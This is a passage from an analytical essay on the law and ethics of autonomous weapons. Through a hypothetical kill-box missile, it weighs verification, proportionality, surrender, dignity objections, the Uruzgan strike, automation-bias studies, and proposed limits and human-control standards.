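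Lawyers have also looked to the Protocol's wording for an answer. The presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt also covers objects that normally have a civilian use. Damian Copeland argues that applying a word like "doubt" requires human thought. Sari replies that a machine can comply with the presumption by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. This works for a blurred image or a poor match, but a friendly tank may match the profile perfectly. The missile's confidence would then stay above the set level, even though this is the case where a well-informed person would have the most doubt.

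Even on the permissive view, a commander may not delegate verification merely because it is convenient. Sari thinks people must verify the target themselves if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. Sari would let a machine perform all four parts only if it is reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs any likely humanitarian harm. Boothby similarly writes that a force should send a crewed mission if the crew could fulfil the duty and an autonomous weapon could not. The ICRC, which starts from the opposite view, says the rules on precautions may require a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike.

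The two camps therefore give much the same advice when a drone with a working video link is already above the box and there is no hurry. The commander should use the drone to check the vehicle before anything strikes it. If the enemy is jamming every link and the tanks will soon be out of reach, Sari might accept the missile's match as the final check, while the ICRC would ask whether, at launch, the commander had been able to judge every possible strike.

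### Proportionality after activation

Whether attacking a tank would cause excessive civilian harm depends on where the tank is, what is near it, and how useful destroying it would be at that point in the battle. Checking that the vehicle is a tank does not settle this. Sari argues that the rule of proportionality applies only once there is a specific military objective, so with an autonomous weapon it applies after activation. The same is true of the duty to choose, among targets that offer a similar advantage, the one whose attack would endanger civilians least. Suppose destroying either of two tanks in the box would be equally useful, but one is beside a well where herders water their animals. Under this duty, the attacker should choose the other tank, but the missile may strike whichever it finds first.

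Sari's argument seems weaker here than for verification, because the proportionality rule is explicitly about expected harm. A commander can estimate the harm to expect from a strike without knowing which tank it will hit, and Boothby's use of pattern-of-life data is one way to do this.

However, an average can hide an unlawful strike. Suppose that in 99 of 100 possible strikes nobody is near the tank, and in the other a bus with 40 passengers passes and everyone on board would die. The expected harm at launch is 0.4 deaths, which some commanders might think acceptable for a tank. Almost nobody would accept 40 deaths for the same tank if they could see the bus. The ICRC's test prevents this averaging because it requires every foreseeable strike to be proportionate. The commander would have to keep buses out, shorten the search or use another weapon.

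The military advantage can be just as hard to estimate, since the same tank may matter far more before a battle than after it. Several states assess the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than part by part. The ICRC accepts this if the strikes belong together, as when loitering weapons destroy several radars in one operation against an air-defence system. But the attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, so a commander could not justify hitting a bus by citing the value of winning the war.

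Sari sees three ways for attackers to comply after activation. One is to have the weapon send what it has found to a person who can assess the surroundings. This requires a communications link and takes time. The delay might be only seconds for one tank in an empty desert, but jamming could make the link impossible.

They can also automate the assessment. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI systems cannot make the judgements of context and value that proportionality requires. The desert missile could not make them, because it has no information about a tank's value to the campaign or about what a bus is.

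The remaining option is to program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, so that it never has to assess how much harm would be excessive. Sari warns that this would severely limit the weapon's usefulness, and that avoiding all damage to civilian property is harder than avoiding harm to civilians themselves. A power line or a parked lorry might stop a lawful attack. An enemy who learned of the rule could also protect its tanks by parking cars beside them.

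The option is more attractive in a desert than in a town. If the staff are right that the box is empty of civilians, the missile will rarely break off, so the rule will seldom interfere with the commander's attack. It matters only when the staff are wrong and there are civilians to protect. The missile would need a better sensor than the desert missile has, because it would have to detect people and vehicles near the target as well as the target itself. If it broke off whenever it detected a person on foot beside the tank, it would also spare crews who had climbed out, whether to surrender or to repair a track, even though the law would have allowed the commander to attack a crew making repairs.

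## Moral objections that remain when no civilian is present

If the staff are right that no herder, bus or friendly patrol is in the box or will enter it before the search ends, and that everything inside belongs to the enemy, any remaining objection to the missile must concern what it does to enemy soldiers. That depends on whether the box holds crewed tanks, radars with nobody near them, or infantry on foot. To attack the infantry, a weapon would need a profile of the human body or of the enemy's uniform.

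### Soldiers who are out of the fight

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attackers to target anyone who is hors de combat. People have this status if they are in the enemy's power, if they clearly express an intention to surrender, or if wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves. They lose it if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The protection also covers people whom the attacker "should" have recognised as hors de combat in the circumstances, so failing to notice is not always an excuse. But Umbrello and Wood (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that such an attack is a war crime only if the attacker knew the person was hors de combat.

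What an attacker should notice depends on what they can see. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* compares infantry clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look at an enemy before firing, with pilots and gunners, who usually cannot. Pilots and gunners are not legally expected to spot wounded soldiers whom the infantry would notice, because people are judged on the information reasonably available when they decided. That rule comes from a trial of German generals after the Second World War. It makes the desert commander's decision easier to defend, since the commander knows nothing about the tank's crew at launch, but the defence is weaker if the commander could have used a weapon that let someone see the crew.

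The same article rejects the claim that a machine would have to read minds to recognise surrender. A soldier who wants to surrender must show it, for instance by dropping a weapon and raising both hands, and some autonomous platforms can already recognise such gestures. This is a good answer for a weapon with a camera close enough to see hands, but the desert missile measures heat and radar returns, which a white flag does not change.

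In the box of unmanned radars, nobody can surrender or be wounded. If a radar does have a crew, they can stop a Harpy's attack by switching off the transmitter, but a tank crew has no comparable way to stop the desert missile.

A defender might reply that the missile attacks the tank, not the people. Umbrello and Wood note that a protected soldier can be harmed near the fighting without a breach of Article 41, as long as nobody made that soldier the object of attack. The reply works if the crew have abandoned the tank and walked some distance away, but not if they are still inside and waving a white flag from the hatch, because attacking the tank would then mean attacking them.

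The problem is worst with infantry. A soldier who surrenders still wears the uniform, and a wounded one is still warm, so both continue to match the profile. A weapon that strikes repeatedly also adds to the number of protected people by leaving soldiers unable to fight. Suppose ten small drones attack a platoon of 30 one after another, and each of the first five kills one unhurt soldier and leaves two more unable to fight. Five soldiers are now dead, ten are helpless and 15 are unhurt. If the sixth drone picks one of the 25 survivors at random, it has a 40% chance of picking someone the law protects.

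The objection about surrendering and wounded soldiers is therefore strong when the targets are infantry, weaker when they are crewed vehicles, and absent when they are unmanned equipment.

### When the enemy is powerless

Umbrello and Wood think the law protects more soldiers than armies usually assume. They imagine a tank brigade in the 1991 Gulf War that meets an Iraqi platoon in open desert, far from anyone else. The Iraqis have rifles but, as far as the tank crews can tell, no radio. They have not surrendered and none of them is wounded, but their rifles cannot damage the tanks. Umbrello and Wood argue that these soldiers are hors de combat because they cannot harm their enemy.

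If infantry are walking beside the tanks, the Iraqis are just as outmatched, but they can now kill someone, so they lose their protection even though nothing about them has changed. On this account, soldiers must be powerless to affect their enemy, not just defenceless, to be protected. The same reasoning protects a company of soldiers in the hills from an armed drone passing overhead, unless the drone is escorting troops whom the company could shoot.

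In another example, a train carrying tanks and their crews is stuck behind a deep river because every bridge strong enough to carry it has been destroyed. Umbrello and Wood consider the crews out of combat as long as they cannot reach the fighting.

This reading of the law is hard to reconcile with how armies fight, since they routinely attack soldiers who cannot hit back. Umbrello and Wood accept that an ordinary supply train far behind the front is a lawful target. They admit they have no direct answer to this objection, but observe that the law is not fully coherent, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in barracks. They also accept that reasonable people may disagree about the Iraqi platoon. Their more modest claim, that no fixed list of features settles whether a soldier is hors de combat, is easier to defend. The answer can depend on who else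 is present or whether a bridge is standing.

A target profile contains none of these facts, but the commander's staff can supply some of them. They can find out before launch that the bridges are down, and that will still be true 20 minutes later. But in a city that one side is capturing, districts may change hands daily, and Umbrello and Wood would protect many more people in a district that the attacker already holds. They conclude that commanders must be able to change a weapon's targeting rules while it is in use.

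The desert missile cannot receive new rules after launch. This matters little in a 20-minute search but would matter a great deal if the weapon patrolled for a week. The demand for adjustable rules is therefore mainly an objection to weapons that stay active for a long time without a communications link, and only if they might attack people.

### A decision about each person

Clearing civilians from an area can answer the objection that a weapon cannot recognise them, even if the weapon itself is not improved. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* argues that campaigners should insist that only humans may make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, rather than rely mainly on an objection that better technology may overcome.

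The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, gives an early and detailed version of this argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Killing a person is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary.
2. It is not arbitrary only if a human has considered whether to take that life, using reason, judgement and compassion.
3. An autonomous weapon starts an attack without any human having done this.
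4. Killing by an autonomous weapon is therefore arbitrary, however accurate the weapon is.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Asaro supports by comparing war with a court. Defendants have a right to due process, which includes the chance to dispute how a rule applies to them and to appeal to human understanding. A computer that always reached the correct verdict would still deny them this. Asaro thinks the rule of distinction likewise requires someone to consider the lives at stake, as well as to sort people into combatants and civilians. Even a machine that sorted people better than any soldier should therefore advise soldiers rather than replace them.

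In a 2013 report to the United Nations, Christof Heyns applied the argument explicitly to enemy fighters. He wrote that a human being somewhere has to decide to use lethal force and accept responsibility for each life lost. If it is inherently wrong to let a machine make that decision, no level of technical performance can justify it.

Heyns (2017) adds that killing in war normally faces two barriers. The attack must be lawful, and a person must also think it warranted in the particular case. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety when he could have shot it down. An autonomous weapon removes the second barrier, and its targets lose even the faint hope that the enemy might take pity on them.

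The argument applies to the tanks, because the people inside die when the missile hits, but not to the box of unmanned radars, where nobody's life is at stake.

It is less clear whether the desert commander has already made the necessary decision. Asaro requires a considered human decision about the lives concerned "in each and every use of force". Heyns requires deliberation at some point in the process, but not necessarily for every release of force, so choosing a cleared area might count. However, Heyns also compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature condemns everyone who meets certain criteria before any of them is tried. The commander similarly condemns the crew of any tank in the box.

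The comparison is fair, but the legislature is much further from the case than the commander is from the attack. It may have passed the law decades before the trial, whereas the commander knows the place, the day and the state of the battle. Heyns considers closeness in time and space crucial to meaningful human control, so his version of the argument applies most strongly to weapons that search for long periods or over large areas. Asaro's version rules out any autonomous weapon used against people, even for a minute.

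### Is dignity the right word?

Heyns says that killing by algorithm violates people's dignity because it reduces them to objects that the weapon has to destroy. Amanda Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) reviews several critics who doubt that appealing to dignity adds much. One of them, Dieter Birnbacher, treats dignity as a set of basic individual rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation. On this view, autonomous weapons mainly threaten the dignity of civilians, who may live in dread of them and cannot easily get away, whereas soldiers know what war involves and may have been able to opt out. If Birnbacher is right, little of the dignity objection remains once the civilians have gone, though the point about opting out may not apply to conscripts.

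*No Right To Mercy* (Zając 2020) treats dignity arguments as claims that combatants have moral rights beyond those in the existing law of war. This seems right about the hope of mercy. Stigler's decision to spare the bomber was admirable, but the law did not require it, and the crew could hardly have complained of an injustice if he had fired. It is better for enemies to spare each other sometimes than never, but this does not give each soldier a right to be considered for mercy.

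*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* sets out a rival account, in which a weapon meets the basic standard of respect if it acts as a responsible combatant would. The desert missile would meet this standard if it destroyed a tank whose crew were fighting, but not if it struck a crew with their hands up. If this is the right test, the appeal to dignity adds little to the objection from surrender.

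The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) points out that even if these weapons violate dignity, the violations would often be invisible. A burnt-out tank looks much the same whether a gunner or an algorithm chose it. This would make a rule based on dignity hard to enforce, but it does not show that the moral claim is false.

Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons but thinks dignity is not the best argument for one. She sees three possible answers to whether these weapons offend against dignity in a way that other weapons do not. The first is that all killing in war offends against dignity, and the second is that every weapon that causes extreme suffering does. The third is that it matters whether whatever makes the decision to kill can value a human life. Autonomous weapons are a special case only on the third answer, and anyone who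 gives it has to explain why a shell, which cannot value a life either, is different.

### The argument from shells and mines

Suppose a patrol reports an enemy company in a one-kilometre map square, and a battery fires a hundred shells into it. The gunners see nobody, and no one has considered individually the soldiers who die. One may have been asleep and another about to surrender. If the square contained no civilians, hardly anyone would say the battery had done something worse than ordinary killing in war.

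Defenders of autonomous weapons can use this to make a parity argument. Firing shells into the square is permissible, even though they kill whoever is there. The desert missile also kills people whom nobody has inspected, but it first checks for a tank, so it would not hit a lorry that a shell would destroy. An additional check cannot make an attack worse, so the missile should be at least as acceptable as the shells.

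*Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* notes that imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly and without medical care, and raises the question of whether precise weapons that kill at once might be an improvement in dignity.

If the battery commander's order counts as a considered decision about whoever is in the square, it is hard to see why the desert commander's order does not count as one about whoever is in a tank in the box. If neither order counts, much of modern artillery use is wrong under Asaro's principle. Asaro acknowledges that mines, some guided missiles and some automatic defences already kill without a specific human decision, but calls them precursors and does not treat them as proof that the practice is acceptable. That is consistent, since an old practice can be wrong, but the principle would then require a much larger change in how armies fight than a ban on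 new weapons would.

Opponents who accept artillery must find a relevant difference between it and the missile. The table compares four weapons.

| Weapon | What a person settles beforehand | What triggers the strike | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell fired into a grid square | The place and the moment | Arrival at that place | About a minute |
| Anti-personnel mine | The place | Anyone who steps on it | Up to many years |
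| Sea mine | The place | A ship's touch, magnetism or sound | Up to many years |
| Desert missile | A 100-square-kilometre box and a target profile | A vehicle that matches | Up to 20 minutes |

*Duration.* The longer a weapon waits, the more likely it is that its targets have stopped fighting. Suppose a tank crew has a one in 1,000 chance of surrendering each minute. The chance that they have surrendered is 0.1% after one minute, about 2% after 20 minutes and about 76% after a day. These figures are invented, and real surrenders tend to come in waves, but they show why a shell is a poor precedent for a weapon that waits all day. The difference is modest for the desert missile. An artillery barrage can also last 20 minutes, although an observer who sees white flags can ask the battery to stop. This reply applies only to weapons that stay active for a long time, especially those that nobody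 can call off.

One objection is that the missile moves around in search of targets, whereas a mine stays where it was laid and a shell lands near where it was aimed. A crew hiding in a valley to avoid the battle would be safe from the mine and the shell, but not from the missile. That crew is still a lawful target, however, and searching the box is roughly like mining all of it for 20 minutes. This would be alarming if the missile could leave the box, but mobility alone is not a reason to object to a weapon that reliably stays inside it.

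One objection is that the weapon is unpredictable. The battery commander knows roughly where the shells will land, while the desert commander cannot say which tank the missile will hit. But if the box holds only enemy tanks whose crews are fighting, hitting one the commander did not expect wrongs nobody. Apart from the risk that a crew tries to surrender, unpredictability then matters mainly if the weapon's software changes in use, so that it no longer attacks only tanks. That worry applies to weapons that learn, whether or not they are confined to a box.

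*Restrictions on mines.* Mines are an awkward precedent because states have restricted them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits its members from using anti-personnel mines. Heyns's report to the United Nations lists the refusal to give machines power over life and death among the reasons. The treaty's preamble gives more prominence to the civilians whom mines kill and maim, often years after a war, and a missile that destroys itself after 20 minutes does not pose that danger. But the treaty does not cover mines designed for vehicles. States accepted weapons that a vehicle can set off when no one is watching, but most of them rejected weapons that a person can set off in the same way. This gives some support for treating a kill box of infantry differently from a kill box of tanks.

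The wording of Article 41 suggests a better reason for doing so. It forbids making a protected person "the object of attack". Gunners who shell a trench are attacking a position, and have not singled out a wounded soldier who happens to be lying in it. A drone that detects the soldier's body heat and dives at it is aimed at that soldier. The additional check that was supposed to make the autonomous weapon better than a shell directs it at someone the law protects. So the parity argument fails for infantry unless the weapon can recognise surrender and incapacity. The argument is much stronger for tanks, because the missile aims at the vehicle, and the weapon's defenders hardly need it for unmanned radars.

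### What repeated use might do

The parity argument compares one strike with another, but some objections concern what happens if armies use such weapons thousands of times. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that killing with autonomous weapons is always systematic. The process turns everyone from the commander to the target into part of a technical system, which encourages users to value the people they target less and weakens the users' own moral agency. This could happen even with no civilians present. For example, staff at a headquarters that opened thirty kill boxes every morning might soon think of the targeted crews only as a number of matches.

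Artillery staff can become just as detached, and the shootings that soldiers described at Netzarim involved no autonomous weapons. So this kind of harm does not require autonomy, though autonomy may make it easier. The worry is about weapons used against people, and grows more with the scale of their use than with the length of any one search.

Heyns makes a broader objection that also applies to the box of radars. Heyns writes that someone could conceivably use an anti-personnel mine lawfully in a particular place, but that the risk of abuse is high enough to justify a general ban. Similarly, a force that buys the desert missile for use in empty deserts might fire it near a town when the war is going badly. On this view, showing that one launch is harmless is not enough, because a rule that permits it will permit others.

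This is a good reason to judge rules as well as individual launches. It supports a complete ban only if no narrower rule would hold. A ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, which several governments and the ICRC favour, would still allow the radar-hunting weapons. Inspectors could partly check compliance by examining what a weapon's sensors can detect. The desert missile is harder to police because its sensors and target profile are the same whether the staff have spent two days clearing the box or have only drawn it on a map.

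## Whether human approval of each target does better

A rule that a person must approve each target looks easier to police than a rule about careful clearing, because inspectors can see whether a weapon has a video link and an approval button. Suppose engineers add both to the desert missile. When it finds a match, it sends a picture to an operator, who has 30 seconds to approve or refuse the strike. The operator might notice a white flag or a bus beside the tank, but might also glance at a grey shape labelled "tank, 94%" and approve the strike because the last fifty were tanks.

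Either way, the operator is in the loop as *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines it, because the process cannot produce a decision without them. The person in Horowitz and Scharre's example who fires whenever a light bulb comes on is also in the loop by that definition. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US statement to the UN expert group that an operator who reflexively approves recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The US delegation added that people can also implement their judgement through automation. Defenders of the desert missile say roughly the same about its commander.

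### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, Americans watched three vehicles for nearly four hours before US helicopters destroyed them. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), a study published by Article 36, uses the US military's own transcripts to reconstruct what the observers saw and said. The observers were not using an autonomous weapon, and they had far more time than an operator would have to approve a missile's target match.

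A US special forces team had landed before dawn near the village of Kohd, with 30 Afghan soldiers and police, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that fighters were gathering to attack them. A gunship crew then spotted three vehicles a few miles to the north, driving towards the village. Only their location linked the vehicles to the radio calls, but the team's air controller immediately said that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on getting enough evidence to attack. The rules of engagement required evidence of hostile intent. A Predator drone crew in Nevada took over the search for it, while image analysts in Florida watched the same video.

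At first the drone crew could see no weapons. The pilot said the men were hiding them under their clothes, and so treated the lack of evidence as a sign of guilt. After about an hour and a half, the crew and the analysts reported rifles, but there were none.

The analysts also reported at least one child. The crew doubted it, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to call out children than rifles. Two hours later the pilot told the controller about two "possible children". Within two minutes, although nothing in the video had changed, the crew and the controller had agreed to call them adolescents. The controller remarked that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

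By then the vehicles had turned west, away from the troops. The crew attributed this to the road and a ridge, and later discussed whether the vehicles were circling to attack from the side. Under the US rules, a threat did not have to be immediate to be "imminent", so the vehicles could count as an imminent threat as long as they might turn back.

When the helicopters attacked, the vehicles were at least 12 km from the troops. The drone crew saw women in the wreckage within six minutes and children within 25. The passengers were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together in the dark for safety. Village elders counted 23 dead, while US investigators counted 15 or 16.

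Major General Timothy McHale, who led the main US investigation, found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, but thought the strike went against the intent of an order to reduce civilian casualties. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the investigation found the drone crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", and the NATO commander punished six officers. A summary on DVIDS, the US military's news service, adds that command posts failed to give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were not hostile. The ground commander approved the strike without clearly understanding who was in the vehicles, and so lacked the information about the target that Article 36 had in mind when it defined meaningful human control.

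Holder does not think the observers knowingly misled anyone. They had decided early on that they wanted to strike and looked for facts that would satisfy the rules. They discussed whether the passengers were attacking or escaping, but never whether they might be civilians. Holder concedes that one case cannot show how common this is, and no other drone operation has such a full public record. But the case refutes the idea that watching a target for a long time is a sufficient safeguard. The analysts had the right information, having seen a child three hours before the strike, but the people between them and the commander explained it away.

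The desert missile would probably not have attacked these vehicles, because they did not resemble tanks. This supports a narrow target profile more than it supports autonomy, and the missile would have been useless if the trucks really had been full of fighters.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

In Uruzgan, people misled one another. An operator who approves a missile's matches must also resist automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies.

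Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for this bias in a survey experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The survey attributed the recommendation to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the source as extensively tested or still in testing.

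Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The differences are modest, but they suggest that an operator given a short introduction to AI could be more deferential than one with no training.

However, changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested system.

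Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, counted the mistakes separately. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%. The difference is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train operators, although the study cannot show that training caused it.

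People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, even though, by Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it. In their experiment, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably exaggerates how much people distrust AI, because some participants may have kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed and been counted as rejecting its advice. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials (516 for the cadets) is about what the design would yield if it included every easier round with AI advice.

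The experiment lasted only ten rounds, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Making the missile more accurate could therefore weaken the operator's check, since an operator who has seen fifty real tanks in a row is likely to examine the fifty-first match less carefully.

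Armies already ask people to approve targets that software proposes. Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. Early reports said that people had only seconds to judge each of Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept. If so, people made an important decision when they set that threshold in advance for many targets at once. That decision is more like the desert commander's than like a check of each target.

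With another system, Maven, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, US commanders reportedly used Maven to make decisions in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Some of that time had been spent on checking, though some was presumably wasted. A person who has to rule on 240 proposals in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns that time pressure may make human oversight of military AI more formal than meaningful.

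### Measuring the person's contribution

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University proposed a way to measure how much such a person adds. The Responsibility Quantification model of Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, is based on how well an outsider could predict the outcome from the machine's output alone. The person's share is

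H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the outcome (strike or no strike) and *Y* is all of the machine's measurements, conclusions and recommendations. H is Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the outcome before *Y* is known, and H(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose the missile's software labels half of the vehicles it examines as tanks. If the operator always follows the label, no uncertainty remains about their decision once the label is known, and their share is zero. If they depart from the label five times in 100, equally often in each direction, 0.29 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so their share is 29%. If they ignore the label and toss a coin, their share is 100%.

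As the coin shows, the model measures influence, not good judgement. A low share does not prove poor control either, because an operator who would refuse every strike on a bus still scores close to zero if the software rarely proposes one. The share is most useful as a warning that a person whose approval appears in the records may have made no difference to the results.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon whose software classifies targets while a person makes the final decision. They assumed a rational operator who knows how good the software is. If the software is more than twice as sensitive as the operator to the difference between targets and other objects, the operator's share falls below 20%. Leaving time aside, it makes no difference whether the operator must approve each strike or can only stop it. People contribute much more when they have information of their own, or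 when they weigh mistakes differently from the designers, for example by treating a civilian death as far worse than a missed tank.

People do not behave in the way that is optimal under the model. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to play factory inspectors and sort long rectangles from short ones, with the help of a red or green signal. For half of the students, the rectangles were so similar that even a perfect judge would have been right only about 69% of the time by sight alone. When these students had a signal that was right 87% of the time, their ideal share of responsibility was 12%, but their actual share was 46%. Their sensitivity scores correspond to about 84% correct, so they would have done better by always following the signal. The other students had an easier task, which a perfect judge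 would have gotten right 87% of the time by sight alone. With the same signal, they reached about 90%, better than the signal alone.

Adding a person to a good machine can therefore make the results worse or better, depending on how well the person can see the difference themselves. The missile's operator would be like the first group when looking at a blurred heat image, but might be like the second with a clear picture from a drone.

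The original model describes averages over many decisions. For inquiries into a single event, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added two scores. The first measures the person's contribution by comparing what they believed with what they would have believed using only the machine's information and using only their own. The second rates how reasonable their action was given what they knew. An operator who saw only the label "tank" would score zero for contribution but could get full marks for reasonableness if the label was usually right. An inquiry that used both scores would be less likely to blame the operator for an error they could not have detected.

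### Approval without understanding or a box without approval

Suppose two forces have the same missile. The first launches it into a kill box that its staff understand well and have carefully cleared. The commander knows what the missile mistakes for a tank, but nobody approves the target it selects. The second force launches it into ordinary traffic and has an operator approve each match without knowing the missile's weaknesses.

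In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, clearing failed in 2% of missions and left 20 civilian vehicles in the box, and the missile hit one of them in about 1.1% of all missions. Suppose the second force's area always contains 20 civilian vehicles and no tank. If its operator refuses half of the false matches, the missile still hits a civilian vehicle in about a third of its missions. To match the 1.1% rate, the operator would have to refuse nearly 99% of false matches.

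| What goes wrong | Well-understood box, no approval | Approval without understanding | Well-understood box and informed approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missile takes a civilian vehicle for a tank | Rare, unless clearing fails | Likely wherever there is traffic | Rarest, if the operator has a good picture |
| A friendly tank enters the area | Staff can prevent a strike if they know where their tanks are | The operator will probably approve, since it is a tank | The operator can check positions again before the strike |
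| A crew surrenders during the search | No safeguard | The operator may miss the signs | The operator can refuse if the signs are visible |
| A bus passes a real tank | Staff can prevent this by watching the roads | The operator may look only at the tank | The operator can wait for the bus to pass |
| Staff wrongly believe that everyone in the area is hostile | No safeguard | No safeguard if the operator shares the belief | A safeguard only if the operator can challenge the belief |

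Clearing the box protects civilians who can be kept away better than human approval of each target does, but approval is the better protection against whatever changes after launch. Uninformed approval adds little to a cleared box beyond a record of who approved the strike if something goes wrong.

Requiring human approval of each target in a cleared box can greatly reduce civilian hits. If the operator refuses 90% of false matches, the missile hits a civilian vehicle in about 0.15% of missions instead of 1.1%. If the operator refuses only 10%, the rate barely changes.

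This calculation assumes that the operator is as alert when clearing has failed as at any other time. That is doubtful, because the operator will usually have heard that the box is clear. An operator who trusts that report may approve a target on an unclear picture, just as a commander who trusts it would choose a looser setting for the missile. Clearing and human approval can therefore fail together, as several checks did for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

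A force could reduce this problem by giving the operator a separate camera and hiding the missile's confidence score until the operator has made a first judgement. It could choose an operator who had no part in clearing the box, and let them refuse a strike without proving that the vehicle is civilian. It could also mix pictures of buses and bulldozers into training and count how many the operator approves as targets. This would give the commander a measured error rate, which is easier to obtain for an operator than for the clearing of a desert.

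An operator can't approve targets if the enemy jams the link, so the force has to decide before launch what the missile will do if it receives no answer. If it breaks off, some tanks will escape. If it strikes anyway, the commander needs a box that would have been good enough to justify the strike without an operator.

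## Limits on area, time and target type that governments and others propose

When a missile may have to act without an operator, the force using it depends on the limits it set before launch. Governments and the ICRC have proposed rules for those limits, and most of the rules cover the area, the length of the search and the kind of target. They disagree about whether clearing the area is enough, and whether someone must also be able to stop the weapon.

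### Three kinds of control

Boulanin and colleagues call for three controls in combination: limits on how a force uses the weapon, control of the weapon's surroundings, and human supervision.

Besides target type, area and time, a force can limit the weapon's task and its effects, for instance with a smaller warhead. It can also build in a way to switch the weapon off or make it fail safely.

A force can also control the environment. The commander can choose a place with no civilians or civilian objects, or keep them out of a place for the length of the operation. Keeping people out is necessary in a village whose residents left yesterday, because they may come back, but not in a stretch of desert that nobody crosses.

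The remaining measures concern the link between person and machine, and allow the user to supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

Boulanin and colleagues consider control of the environment insufficient on its own, based on what law, ethics and military practice each require. Each kind of control leaves a gap that another can fill. Clearing a kill box, for example, does not protect people outside it from a missile that flies out. Under the legal test Boulanin and colleagues propose, the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and be able to limit them as the law requires.

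A defender of the desert missile could still point to the words "where necessary" and argue that if the desert really is empty, perhaps nobody needs to intervene. Boulanin and colleagues do not exclude this, since they accept that the right mix of measures depends on the circumstances. But the commander would have to explain why this operation can do without supervision, and pointing out that the staff had cleared the box would not be enough. Boulanin and colleagues add that ethical concerns may also require more than the law does, especially if the weapon is aimed at people.

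### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which does not use the phrase "human control", requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The United States chose "judgment" because a person can control a weapon without exercising judgment, for example by approving every strike by reflex. A commander can also judge well and then have no further contact with the weapon. In the US view, people exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, even if nobody steers it or approves each shot. "Appropriate" reflects the belief that no single level of involvement suits every weapon. A ship's gun may have to stop a missile within seconds, while staff can study a bridge for a week before bombing it.

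Boulanin and colleagues think the rival phrases have much in common, because under all of them people must have some form of control over force in specific attacks. The phrases differ on how and when people must exercise that control. The difference is large in the desert, where a careful decision to launch could satisfy the US standard by itself.

The directive sets a requirement on area and time but gives no figures. Testing, training and procedure must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, and within any other relevant constraints. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or seek further input from the operator before continuing. The desert missile has no link to its operator, so it would have to end the engagement.

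This safeguard works only for limits that the weapon can measure. A missile with a clock and a navigation system can detect that its 20 minutes are over or that it has reached the edge of the box. The commander also requires that no civilians be inside the box, but the missile has no sensor for this and would keep searching after a civilian convoy drove in.

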